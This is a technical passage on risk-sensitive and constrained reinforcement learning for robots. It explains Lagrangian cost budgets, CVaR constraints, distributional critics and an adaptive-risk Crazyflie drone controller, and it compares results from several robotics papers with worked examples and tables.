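With a budget of 25, the best policy in the example takes the shortcut in half of its episodes, for an average reward of 8.5 and an average cost of 25. No fixed weight λ makes this mixture the single best policy. At λ = 0.1, the shortcut, the detour and every mixture of them score 6, and at any other weight, always taking one of the two routes scores highest.

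The usual way to train such a policy is to let the algorithm find the weight. It uses the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

and looks for the policy that maximises L and the λ that minimises it. After each batch of episodes with average cost Ĉ, it updates the multiplier λ with a step size k:

λ ← max(0, λ + k(Ĉ − d))

The penalty weight λ rises when the robot's cost exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. In the example, with k = 0.001 and λ starting at zero, each batch on the shortcut adds 0.015 to λ. After seven batches λ reaches 0.105 and the robot switches to the detour. The next update lowers λ to 0.09, the robot switches back, and the cycle repeats. The average cost over training approaches 25, as intended, but the final policy has a cost of either 10 or 40. Neural network policies usually change more gradually, but they can oscillate too. *CRAX* (2026),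 a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a method that updates λ with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that also responds to the current size of the error and its rate of change.

Deep learning versions train two value networks, or critics. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, one estimates future reward and the other future cost, and the policy network learns to choose actions with a high value of the first estimate minus λ times the second. SAC-Lagrangian adds this to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards some randomness in the policy to encourage exploration.

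With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to express reward and safety in the same units. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy within the budget stays the same and the multiplier λ settles at ten times its old value. But the budget covers the whole trajectory, so it doesn't guarantee safety in any particular state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this limitation by replacing the single multiplier with a network.

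### The same average, different disasters

A budget on average cost also ignores how the cost is spread over episodes. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, an erratic policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. A steady policy has a cost of 10 in every episode. Suppose also that the erratic policy always earns a reward of 20 and the steady one 18.

Both have an average cost of 10, well within the budget of 25, so the constraint allows both and the algorithm picks the erratic one. Using a fixed penalty leads to the same choice, whatever its weight λ, because it subtracts λ × 10 from both scores.

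CVaR distinguishes the erratic policy from the steady one. High costs are the bad outcomes here, so a lower CVaR is better. At α = 0.1, it is 100 for the erratic policy and 10 for the steady one. Whether the erratic policy meets the budget of 25 depends on α. Its CVaR is 10/α for any α of 0.1 or more, so it meets the budget only if α is at least 0.4.

### A budget for the worst episodes

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, replaced the average in the constraint with CVaR:

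maximise E[R] subject to CVaR(α) of C ≤ d

Estimating CVaR from fresh episodes at every update would be slow, so their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, assumes that future cost follows a Gaussian distribution. One network estimates its mean Q_C(s, a) and another its variance V_C(s, a). The mean satisfies the usual Bellman equation for a fixed policy. When the current state and action fix the immediate cost, the equation for the variance reduces to

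V_C(s, a) = γ² ( E[V_C(s′, a′)] + Var[Q_C(s′, a′)] )

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the next step, and the second is the uncertainty about which next step occurs. CVaR then has a closed form:

CVaR(α) = Q_C + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α) × √V_C

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor in front of the standard deviation is about 0.19 at α = 0.9, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. At α = 1 it is zero, and the algorithm reduces to SAC-Lagrangian. The algorithm replaces the average cost with this CVaR in both the policy's objective and the update of λ.

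Yang and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks with a budget of 15. They trained each algorithm three times for 3 million steps. The table gives results from 300 test episodes per algorithm on the task where the goal and hazards stay in place and only the robot's starting position varies. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits average cost by restricting each policy update.

| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
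|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring cost | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its budget, but its worst tenth of episodes cost two and a half times as much as the worst tenth for the algorithm that ignored cost. Those episodes account for 14.2 of its average cost of 14.3, so it behaved almost exactly like the erratic policy. Only the version with α = 0.1 kept the cost of its worst tenth under 15, and it had the lowest reward of the trained policies. The loss of reward was modest, given that a random policy scored −20.1. The version with α = 0.9 beat SAC-Lagrangian on both reward and cost, though three training runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from small differences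 in reward.

### When the tail is heavier than the formula

The Gaussian formula can badly underestimate the CVaR of a heavy-tailed cost. The erratic policy's cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so at α = 0.1 the formula gives a CVaR of about 63, when the true value is 100. Both are over the budget of 25. But for a policy that costs 8 in 90% of episodes and 28 in the rest, the formula gives 20.5, which is within the budget, when the true value is 28.

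A distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ can have a CVaR as high as μ + 3σ at α = 0.1, compared with μ + 1.75σ for a Gaussian. At α = 0.01 the figures are about μ + 9.9σ and μ + 2.7σ, so the Gaussian formula can underestimate CVaR by more when the designer chooses a smaller, more cautious α. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. If one episode in 100 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, it gives 185 at α = 0.1, while the true CVaR is 100.

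The Gaussian critic comes from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which acknowledges that a Gaussian has light tails but argues that the collision penalty limited the loss in its tasks. That argument is weaker for Safety Gym, where a robot stuck in a hazard keeps incurring cost, up to 1,000 in an episode.

Yang, Simão and colleagues followed up with *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), which replaced the Gaussian with a network that learns the quantiles of future cost and so assumes no particular shape for the cost distribution. They found this version was more conservative and did better when costs were not Gaussian.

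Even with better quantiles, a policy can satisfy the constraint on the critics' estimates and still have episodes with high total cost, because the critics discount future costs. With Yang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, a hazard 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its cost.

### Reweighting whole episodes

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University changed the objective itself, so that bad episodes count for more and good ones for less. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, started from cumulative prospect theory, a model of human decisions by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In this model people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and they give rare outcomes too much weight. One form of the weighting is

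w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With δ = 0.61, for example, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5% and a 50% chance as about 42%.

The robot had to reach a goal 10 units away, crossing a space with 10 pedestrians who avoided one another but couldn't see it. It earned 0.1 per unit of progress and lost 0.02 per unit of time. A collision ended the episode but carried no separate penalty. The researchers first trained a network to maximize average reward, then reset its last layer and retrained only that layer with one of three objectives: the prospect-theory value, the average, or CVaR at α = 0.25. Because the prospect-theory value has no simple gradient formula, they estimated the gradient by shifting all the layer's weights in a random direction, then in the opposite one, and comparing the resulting episodes. They tested each policy in 5,000 episodes with 10 pedestrians and in additional episodes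 with 11 to 15.

| Objective | Average reward (10 / 11–15) | Reward at the lowest 1% (10 / 11–15) | Reached the goal (10 / 11–15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.418 / 0.358 | −0.172 / −0.066 | 29.4% / 18.8% |
| Prospect theory | 0.432 / 0.375 | −0.085 / −0.123 | 34.3% / 24.0% |
| CVaR | 0.262 / 0.239 | −0.029 / −0.020 | 2.8% / 1.8% |

The prospect-theory robot moved a little more slowly towards the goal but reached it more often. It kept that advantage in larger crowds than it had seen in training, but lost its advantage in the worst episodes. In the lowest 1%, it did worse than the robot trained on the average.

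The CVaR robot had the best worst-case results but almost never reached its destination. Its episodes lasted 8.6 time units on average, less than the roughly 10 that a full crossing takes at top speed, so most probably ended in collisions. An early collision brought only a small penalty because little time had passed. CVaR protects only against outcomes that the reward penalizes, and this reward did not penalize collisions themselves.

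Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, generalised the method to almost any weighting. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of total episode reward r, and u(r) the value placed on that reward. The objective is

J = ∫ u(r) dw(F(r))

With u(r) = r, the choice w(p) = p gives the ordinary mean, and w(p) = min(p/α, 1) gives CVaR. The algorithm sorts a batch of episodes by reward and multiplies each one's policy gradient by the slope of w at its rank. The "pessimistic" setting that worked best was

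w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η), with η = 0.5

An episode at the 5th percentile then gets about 2.0 times the weight it has in the mean, one at the median 0.88 times, and one at the 95th percentile 0.39 times. CVaR at α = 0.1 instead multiplies the weight of the worst tenth of episodes by 10 and discards the rest. Discarding them caused the blindness to success in the guarded maze.

The following choices result from applying the four methods to the erratic and steady policies. The two penalties use λ = 0.2, and the two constraints use a budget of 25.

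| Method | Erratic policy | Steady policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 18 | 18 − 0.2 × 10 = 16 | Erratic |
| Average cost constraint | Cost 10, allowed | Cost 10, allowed | Erratic |
| CVaR constraint, α = 0.1 | Cost 100, not allowed | Cost 10, allowed | Steady |
| Reweighted penalty, η = 0.5 | 20 − 0.2 × 21.7 ≈ 15.7 | 18 − 0.2 × 10 = 16 | Steady |

Reweighting makes the penalty sensitive to the tail, but the designer still has to choose λ. Below about 0.17, the erratic policy wins again.

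### Why mild pessimism can help the mission

Markowitz and colleagues tested their 2023 method on six of Safety Gym's most crowded tasks, with five training runs each. When they gave each violation a fixed penalty, η = 0.5 achieved a higher total reward and a lower cost than two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, in five tasks, and η = 0.25 did so in the sixth. They also built a constrained version, CRiSP, and capped its average cost at half that of an agent that ignored hazards. CRiSP earned more reward than the other constrained methods at the same cost in all six tasks. Because the cap applies only to average cost, these results don't show that the worst episodes were safe.

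Optimising an objective other than the average produced a better average partly because of its effect on exploration. While emphasising good episodes concentrates the policy on what already works, emphasising bad ones pushes it away from particular mistakes without settling on one alternative. Its actions therefore stay varied for longer, and it is less likely to get stuck with a mediocre strategy.

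Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because a rival method, FOCOPS, varied its actions even more but earned less reward. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that pessimism also focuses learning where it is most useful. Once the robot learns to handle one kind of bad episode, another kind becomes the worst and receives the most weight. However, raising η further eventually reduced reward.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

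In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to reach as many goals as possible among 10 obstacles and 10 restricted areas. Over 100 test episodes, it reached 239 goals when trained with no safety term, 329 with a penalty on average cost and 448 with a penalty on CVaR, at nearly the same violation cost. But the CVaR penalty depends on stored costs, which the network's parameters can't change, and the two risk levels tested gave identical results, so it is unclear whether this penalty caused the gain.

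Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, combine a quantile cost critic with a penalty multiplier that responds to the CVaR of cost in recent episodes, so a critic that underestimates danger can't keep the penalty too low. They also prove that the error in estimated CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error of the quantiles divided by √α, or up to about three times the quantile error at α = 0.1. The method had or tied for the lowest average cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the four-legged Ant robot it also had the highest reward, 3,104, with a cost of 3.6 against a budget of 25. Its rewards were less impressive on navigation tasks, and the comparison covers average cost, not the worst episodes.

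Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. None brought CVaR at α = 0.1, which averages over the worst tenth of episodes, under the budget of 25, and the lowest value was 110. They then tried stronger constraints in 38 training runs, including quantile critics and multipliers driven by CVaR. Reward collapsed towards zero before the worst tenth of episodes came within budget. Running robots were much easier to control. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, combines a CVaR penalty with optimistic exploration.

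| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (PointGoal1) | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| Navigation (PointGoal1) | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Navigation (PointButton1) | OQ-SAC | 1.2 | 99 | 397 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

The CVaR penalty wasn't essential to the success on running tasks. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost was also safe on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. SAC-Lagrangian was safe too when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, although they ran each setting only once. A running robot can earn most of its reward while staying just below the speed limit, so safe and successful episodes are common. But a different risk measure doesn't create a safe route when the route to the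 goal leads through hazards. On PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were within budget.

Tetteh and Fleming also retested Worst-Case SAC with its Gaussian critic on running tasks. It was safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, though its reward on Ant was −683. On Hopper, its CVaR averaged 180. That result fits the worry about heavy tails but doesn't prove it, because they fixed the multiplier at 5 instead of letting it adapt.

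Tuning also makes results hard to compare across papers. On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian achieved a reward of 15.0 at an average cost of 20 in Keswani and colleagues' tests, but 25.4 at a cost of 48 in Tetteh and Fleming's.

### The value judgement in the settings

A critic could object that using a risk measure presents a value judgement as a statistical setting. The value of α determines how much of the mission the robot gives up to avoid rare harm, and the robot's operator and a pedestrian in its path might reasonably disagree about it. Prospect theory adds more such choices, including the reference point that separates gains from losses. In the crowd experiment, Markowitz and colleagues set this point at the reward for getting halfway to the goal, less an allowance for time.

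But a fixed penalty contains the same kind of judgement. A weight of 0.2 means five steps in a hazard cancel one unit of reward. Using the average is also a judgement, because it treats one episode with a cost of 1,000 as no worse than 100 episodes with a cost of 10. The choice of what to count matters too, as the missing collision penalty showed.

A CVaR constraint at least lets outsiders dispute the judgement, because it sets an explicit limit, here an average of 25 steps in a hazard over the worst tenth of episodes. The limit alone doesn't show how much this safety reduces the mission's reward, but the multiplier λ can. In the shortcut example λ settles around 0.1, so lowering the limit from 25 steps to 15 would reduce the robot's reward by about one unit per episode.

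## A small drone that changes its risk level in flight

The designers of the Safety Gym robots chose a degree of caution before training that stayed the same for the whole task. But the right degree can change during a trip. A good pilot is less cautious when cruising in fair weather than when landing in a storm. *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2023) uses this comparison to introduce a drone controller from Delft University of Technology that adjusts its CVaR level ten times a second.

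The drone is a Crazyflie, a 27.5-gram quadcopter about 9 centimetres wide. Its four laser rangefinders have a range of 4 metres and point forwards, backwards, left and right, so it can't detect a pole between two beams. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on such drones, warns that policies trained to maximise average return are dangerous for fragile aircraft with so little sensing.

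At each step, the policy picks one of four directions and one of three speeds, up to 1 metre per second. The drone gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 25 for a collision. It loses up to 0.75 points for each step within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, and 0.1 for any other step.

The drone cannot detect a pole that stands between its sensor beams, so two flights with identical sensor readings can end differently if only one of them has a pole there. Because the drone cannot observe the cause, it faces the difference as aleatoric uncertainty, as a drone without a wind sensor does with gusts.

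### Learning a whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the whole return distribution instead of only its mean, using a version of the Bellman equation in which the return Z is a random quantity:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ r + γZ(s′, a′)

The symbol =ᴰ means the two sides have the same distribution. For example, suppose a move leads to open space with probability 0.8, where the return is always 40. Otherwise it leads to clutter, where the return is 40 or −25 with equal probability. Ignoring discounting and the cost of the step, the move's return is 40 with probability 0.9 and −25 with probability 0.1. An ordinary network would learn only the mean, 33.5.

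A quantile network describes the distribution by its values at several levels τ between 0 and 1. The 0.1-quantile, for instance, is the return that 10% of outcomes fall below. To learn these values, the network needs a loss function that is lowest at the right quantile. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, give the standard one, where u is the target minus the current estimate:

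ρ(u) = u × (τ − 1{u < 0})

A target above the estimate pushes it up with strength τ, and a target below pushes it down with strength 1 − τ. At τ = 0.1, a target below the estimate therefore pushes nine times as hard as one above it, and the estimate settles where 10% of targets lie below it.

Suppose a network estimates three quantiles of an action's return, currently 0, 20 and 40. The drone takes the action, receives a reward of −0.1 and reaches a state whose three quantiles are −20, 30 and 40. With γ = 0.99, the targets are −19.9, 29.6 and 39.5. To update each estimate, the network compares it with every target, averages the resulting adjustments and multiplies the average by a step size, here 6.

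| Level τ | Estimate | Targets above / below | Average push | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0 | 2 / 1 | (2 × 1/6 − 5/6) / 3 = −1/6 | −1 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 2 / 1 | (2 × 1/2 − 1/2) / 3 = +1/6 | 21 |
| 5/6 | 40 | 0 / 3 | (−3 × 1/6) / 3 = −1/6 | 39 |

The lowest estimate falls even though two of the three targets are above it, because it is meant to track bad outcomes. In this basic version, each push depends only on whether the target is above or below the estimate, not on how far away it is. Liu and colleagues used a common variant, the quantile Huber loss, in which the pushes shrink as an estimate nears its target.

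An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the observation and a quantile level τ as inputs and outputs that quantile of the return for every action. Training the Delft network used 16 random levels for the estimates and 16 for the targets, which gave 256 comparisons for each recorded step. The trained network can output the quantile at any level.

### From quantiles to caution

CVaR at level α averages the quantiles below α, so the drone can act cautiously by drawing quantile levels between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1. It averages the outputs for each action and takes the action with the highest average. The Delft drone averaged over 64 levels.

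The following quantiles are for two possible moves.

| Move | τ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Average of all five | Average of lowest two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −25 | 30 | 42 | 44 | 45 | 27.2 | 2.5 |
| Slow | 15 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 28 | 23.4 | 18.5 |

The drone moves fast at α = 1 and slowly at α = 0.4. Both settings use the same network, so changing the risk level requires no retraining. Liu and colleagues trained the network for this by drawing a new α for each episode, so that its data included both bold and cautious flights.

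Even if the network learns perfectly, changing α makes the learned distribution only approximately right for the new policy, because an action's return depends on the actions that follow it, and the new α changes those too. Researchers have used Atari-style games to test a separate question, whether learned distributions match real outcomes.

### How the drone sets its level

The drone's measure of uncertainty is the spread of the lower half of the return distribution. Let V be the average squared distance between the median and the quantiles below it, for the action just chosen. Two weights, w₁ and w₂, determine the risk level:

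w₁ ← w₁ − k(V_now − V_before)

w₂ ← w₂ + k(V_now − V_before)

α = 0.1 + 0.9 × e^w₁ / (e^w₁ + e^w₂)

When V rises, w₁ and α fall and the drone becomes more cautious. The constants keep α between 0.1 and 1. In one simulated flight, the drone started risk-neutral, at α = 1, and flew at full speed for two seconds. It was cautious among the obstacles until about the eighth second, then returned to risk-neutral flight at the end.

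The current α depends only on how far V is from its starting value, because the successive changes in V add up to its total change. The rule therefore has no real memory, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a forecast. With their step size, k = 0.5, and weights that start 4 apart, α is 0.98 at first, 0.55 once V has risen by 4 and 0.12 once it has risen by 8. These rises are small, since a predicted 5% chance of a return 50 points below the median adds 250 to V. The rule may therefore tend to jump between high and low α instead of adjusting it gradually.

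The method can also make the drone less cautious when a crash is likely, because V measures the spread of outcomes rather than danger. If a crash becomes more likely than not, the median outcome is itself a crash, the outcomes below it are much the same, and V falls towards zero. This may do little harm, since even a risk-neutral policy avoids a probable crash when it can, but it means α is not a reliable indicator of danger.

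### Simulated and real flights

Liu and colleagues tested each controller in 300 random layouts, 100 each with 2, 6 and 12 obstacles. With 2 obstacles, each controller reached the goal in 84% to 88% of flights. The table shows the results with 12 obstacles, where the remaining flights ran out of time.

| Risk level | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Flight time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
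| Fixed, α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 |
| Fixed, α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 |
| Fixed, α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 |

The adaptive drone collided about as rarely as one fixed at the most cautious setting and flew much faster. It succeeded in only three more flights out of 100 than the drone fixed at α = 0.25, a difference that could be chance. The drop in collisions, from 25 to 15, is more convincing.

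For the real flights, the researchers placed artificial trees, boards and cylinders in three 10-by-10-metre spaces. Each of three controllers made 15 flights.

| Risk level | Successes | Collisions | Average time in the three spaces (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, α = 0.1 | 15 | 0 | 14.4, 16.7, 21.5 |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 10 | 5 | 10.1, 12.5, no successes |
| Adaptive | 15 | 0 | 12.3, 13.4, 18.0 |

The adaptive drone was as safe as the cautious one and took roughly 15% to 20% less time. But the researchers didn't fly the intermediate fixed risk levels, which had come closest to matching it in simulation. The adaptive drone had no collisions in fifteen flights, though its true collision rate could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. It also relied on a motion-capture system to track its position and a laptop to run the policy, neither of which it would have outdoors.

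The researchers also placed a U-shaped obstacle in the drone's path, and all the controllers, including the adaptive one, got stuck in its corner. Liu and colleagues think the drones had rarely met this shape in training. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of experience is epistemic, and V isn't designed to measure it. *DRL-ORA* (2023) describes a controller that adjusts its risk level to epistemic uncertainty instead. Over 500 test runs in the Delft simulator, this controller scored higher than the other methods, especially with 6 and 12 obstacles.

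### Risk level as an input

The Delft drone can compare all twelve of its possible moves. A robot that chooses its speed and turning rate from a continuous range can't compare every option, so a second network, the actor, has to propose the action. The actor is normally trained for one risk level, so changing the level requires training a new actor.

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) at NAVER LABS in South Korea solved this in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* by giving both the actor and the quantile critic the risk level as an additional input. They drew a random level for each training episode and new levels whenever the networks learned from stored experience, so the networks could learn about many risk levels from the same recorded step. Drawing new levels reduced collisions by about a third or more compared with reusing the stored level.

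They tested a simulated wheeled robot over 500 episodes in 50 new environments. The robot had either a narrow field of view or a full 360-degree view with only one in ten range readings. The table compares the results with those of SAC, which maximises average return.

| Agent | Collisions per episode (narrow / sparse) | Reward (narrow / sparse) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable, α = 0.25 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 404 / 488 |
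| Adjustable, α = 0.5 | 0.59 / 0.29 | 451 / 512 |
| Adjustable, α = 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 452 / 508 |
| Adjustable, α = 1 | 1.15 / 0.55 | 459 / 505 |
| SAC | 1.76 / 1.62 | 477 / 492 |

Lower levels generally meant fewer collisions. But the adjustable agent collided less often than SAC even at α = 1, where both maximise the average, so caution can't explain the whole improvement. Doubling the collision penalty for a risk-neutral agent was less effective, with 1.58 and 0.81 collisions.

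The best results came from a different risk measure, which gives every quantile some weight but low ones more. At one setting, the weight falls linearly from 2 at the lowest quantile to 0 at the highest. With the narrow view, the agent using this setting earned 515 points, more than any other agent, with 0.58 collisions.

Choi and colleagues then ran the agents on a real robot along a 53.7-metre office course, once in each direction. SAC collided five times in its two runs. The adjustable agent had two minor collisions in eight runs, both at less cautious settings. Agents trained separately for each risk level had no collisions in eight runs, although one of them was much slower. Making the agent adjustable may slightly reduce safety, but there were too few runs to tell.

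*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to walking. The critic learns a distribution of returns, a risk measure turns it into a single value, and PPO uses that value to train the policy. Adjusting one parameter shifts the behaviour from risk-averse to risk-seeking without changing the reward function. The researchers demonstrated the method in simulation and on ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

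An operator can adjust the NAVER and ANYmal controllers while they run, but neither has a built-in rule like the Delft drone's for deciding when more caution is needed.

### Planning for the worst of many preferences

CVaR ignores every quantile above α. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) addresses this by ranking actions by a weighted average of their mean return and their CVaR. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the single risk level with a family of preferences.

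In their method, a preference is a set of weights w₁ to w_K on K quantiles z₁ to z_K. During training, the agent draws random weights at each decision. These vary widely at first and gradually approach equal weights, so the agent explores many attitudes to risk but ends up learning approximately the risk-neutral values. In operation, it scores each action by the least favourable weights within a set distance ρ of equal ones:

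score = minimum over w of Σ w_k z_k, subject to Σ w_k ln(K w_k) ≤ ρ

The worst weights are proportional to exp(−λz_k), with λ just large enough to reach the limit on how much the weights can change. The entropic risk measure uses the same exponential reweighting, but it penalizes the change instead of setting a fixed limit on it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Delft drone task and on a simulated boat among obstacles and whirlpools that it couldn't sense. They also reran the Delft rule for setting α. The table shows success rates, and those for the boat are from the hardest setting.

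| Task and training method | Best fixed level | Delft rule | Worst of the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, ordinary IQN | 73.3% | 65.3% | Not tested |
| Boat, new training | 82.7% | 72.0% | 86.7% |
| Drone, ordinary IQN | 70.2% | 68.7% | Not tested |
| Drone, new training | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

The Delft rule never beat the best fixed risk level, even on its own task. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody knows the best fixed level in advance, but it still weakens the case for adapting α to the spread of predicted returns.

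Most of the improvement in the drone task came from the new training. The worst-case scoring added almost nothing because its settings made it nearly risk-neutral. For small ρ, the score is approximately the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues used ρ = 0.005 for the boat and 0.0001 for the drone, which subtracts about 0.1 and 0.014 standard deviations, respectively. By comparison, CVaR at α = 0.9 subtracts 0.19 standard deviations for a Gaussian return.

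With strong caution (α = 0.25), the boat's newly trained agent reached the goal in only 9% of the easiest environments and collided or left the permitted area in 88%. A smaller α therefore doesn't guarantee fewer bad outcomes.

### The best choice at each step can be wrong overall

The Delft, NAVER and ANYmal controllers share a theoretical problem. In every state, they choose actions using the CVaR of the remaining return. Doing this doesn't in general maximise the CVaR of the whole episode's return.

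This example adapts one from Lim and Malik. A drone is looking for a way through a wall of obstacles. With probability 0.7 it finds a clear gap, earns 10 points and finishes. Otherwise it has no points yet and can either land for a guaranteed 1 point or try a second gap, which earns 10 points with probability 0.7 and nothing with probability 0.3. Its risk level is α = 0.2.

When the drone chooses, the worst 20% of outcomes at the second gap are all failures, so the gap has a CVaR of 0. Landing has a CVaR of 1, so the drone lands, although this is the wrong plan over the whole episode.

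| Plan after missing the first gap | Returns over the episode | CVaR of the episode, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 1 (30%), 10 (70%) | 1 |
| Try the second gap | 0 (9%), 10 (91%) | (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 10) / 0.2 = 5.5 |

A drone that has missed the first gap is already in the unluckiest 30% of episodes. The worst 20% of all episodes make up two-thirds of that 30%, so the drone should now average over the worst two-thirds of outcomes. If it instead starts again with α = 0.2, it plans for the worst 20% of that 30%, or 6% of all episodes.

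This conflict is called time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the start no longer looks best when the same criterion is applied later. One way to avoid it is to define risk recursively, by taking the CVaR of the next reward plus the CVaR of everything after it. This nested, or dynamic, CVaR is time-consistent, but it compounds the pessimism at every step, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains. Here it gives the two-gap plan a value of 0, although the plan fails in only 9% of episodes.

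The usual quantile method doesn't maximise nested CVaR either. Suppose the drone must first choose whether to land for 1 point or commit to trying both gaps. The quantile network learns the full distribution of outcomes from the two attempts, calculates a value of 5.5 for them and chooses the gaps, even though landing has the higher nested CVaR. Lim and Malik prove that the quantile method can end up maximising neither objective.

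The effect also appeared in a three-step task with a choice between a bold action, which had a higher average reward, and a steadier one. Over the whole task, the bold action is better at any α above about 0.63, but the usual method chose the steadier action in the last step at any α below 0.83 because it ignored the rewards already collected. In the video game Asterix, the usual method did worse than risk-neutral training even on CVaR.

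The objection means that α loses its plain meaning. A Delft drone at α = 0.1 isn't following the best policy for the worst 10% of flights, so an outsider can't use the setting to judge how bad those flights will be. When α also changes in flight, there is no single level whose CVaR the drone could be maximising. The objection doesn't show that these robots are unsafe, and their collision counts are still evidence about their safety.

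### Keeping track of a target

The repair starts from the formula for CVaR as the maximum over η of η − (1/α)E[max(η − Z, 0)]. If η is fixed, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below η. The agent treats η as a target s and updates what remains of it after every reward:

s ← (s − r)/γ

In the example, the right target is 10. After missing the first gap, the drone still needs 10 points. Landing would leave it 9 short, while trying the second gap leaves it 3 short on average, so it tries the gap. The CVaR is 10 − (0.3 × 3)/0.2 = 5.5, as before. If the drone had needed only 1 more point, landing would have met the target exactly and been the better choice. The drone's caution thus changes during the episode with the number of points it still needs, not with a separate estimate of uncertainty.

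The policy needs only this remaining target from the history, a result *Beyond CVaR* (2025) credits to a 2011 proof by Bäuerle and Ott. Lim and Malik used the target in a quantile network by choosing actions based on expected shortfall. To keep the network simple, they left the target out of its inputs, and their guarantees cover only tasks in which the best action never depends on the target. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also objects that they didn't prove learning converges.

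Many published algorithms instead track the risk level itself, which rose from 0.2 to two-thirds in the example. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this works for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when finding the best one, however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels.

In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and a robot starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it always receives 10. In the other it can take 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The CVaR is −14 if it gambles and 0 if it doesn't, so the best possible value is 0, but the algorithm calculates 4.

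The algorithm uses the dual form of CVaR, in which the probabilities change in the most harmful way allowed. The error arises because the algorithm lets the robot see that change before picking an action, whereas a real policy has to pick first. Methods that track the remaining target don't have this problem. Godbout and Durand (2025) examine the limits of the dual approach further in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

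Those methods have a practical drawback, since in Bäuerle and Ott's version the agent receives no reward until the episode ends. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, solved this by rewarding each step for how much it reduces the shortfall:

step reward = max(s, 0) − max(s − r, 0)

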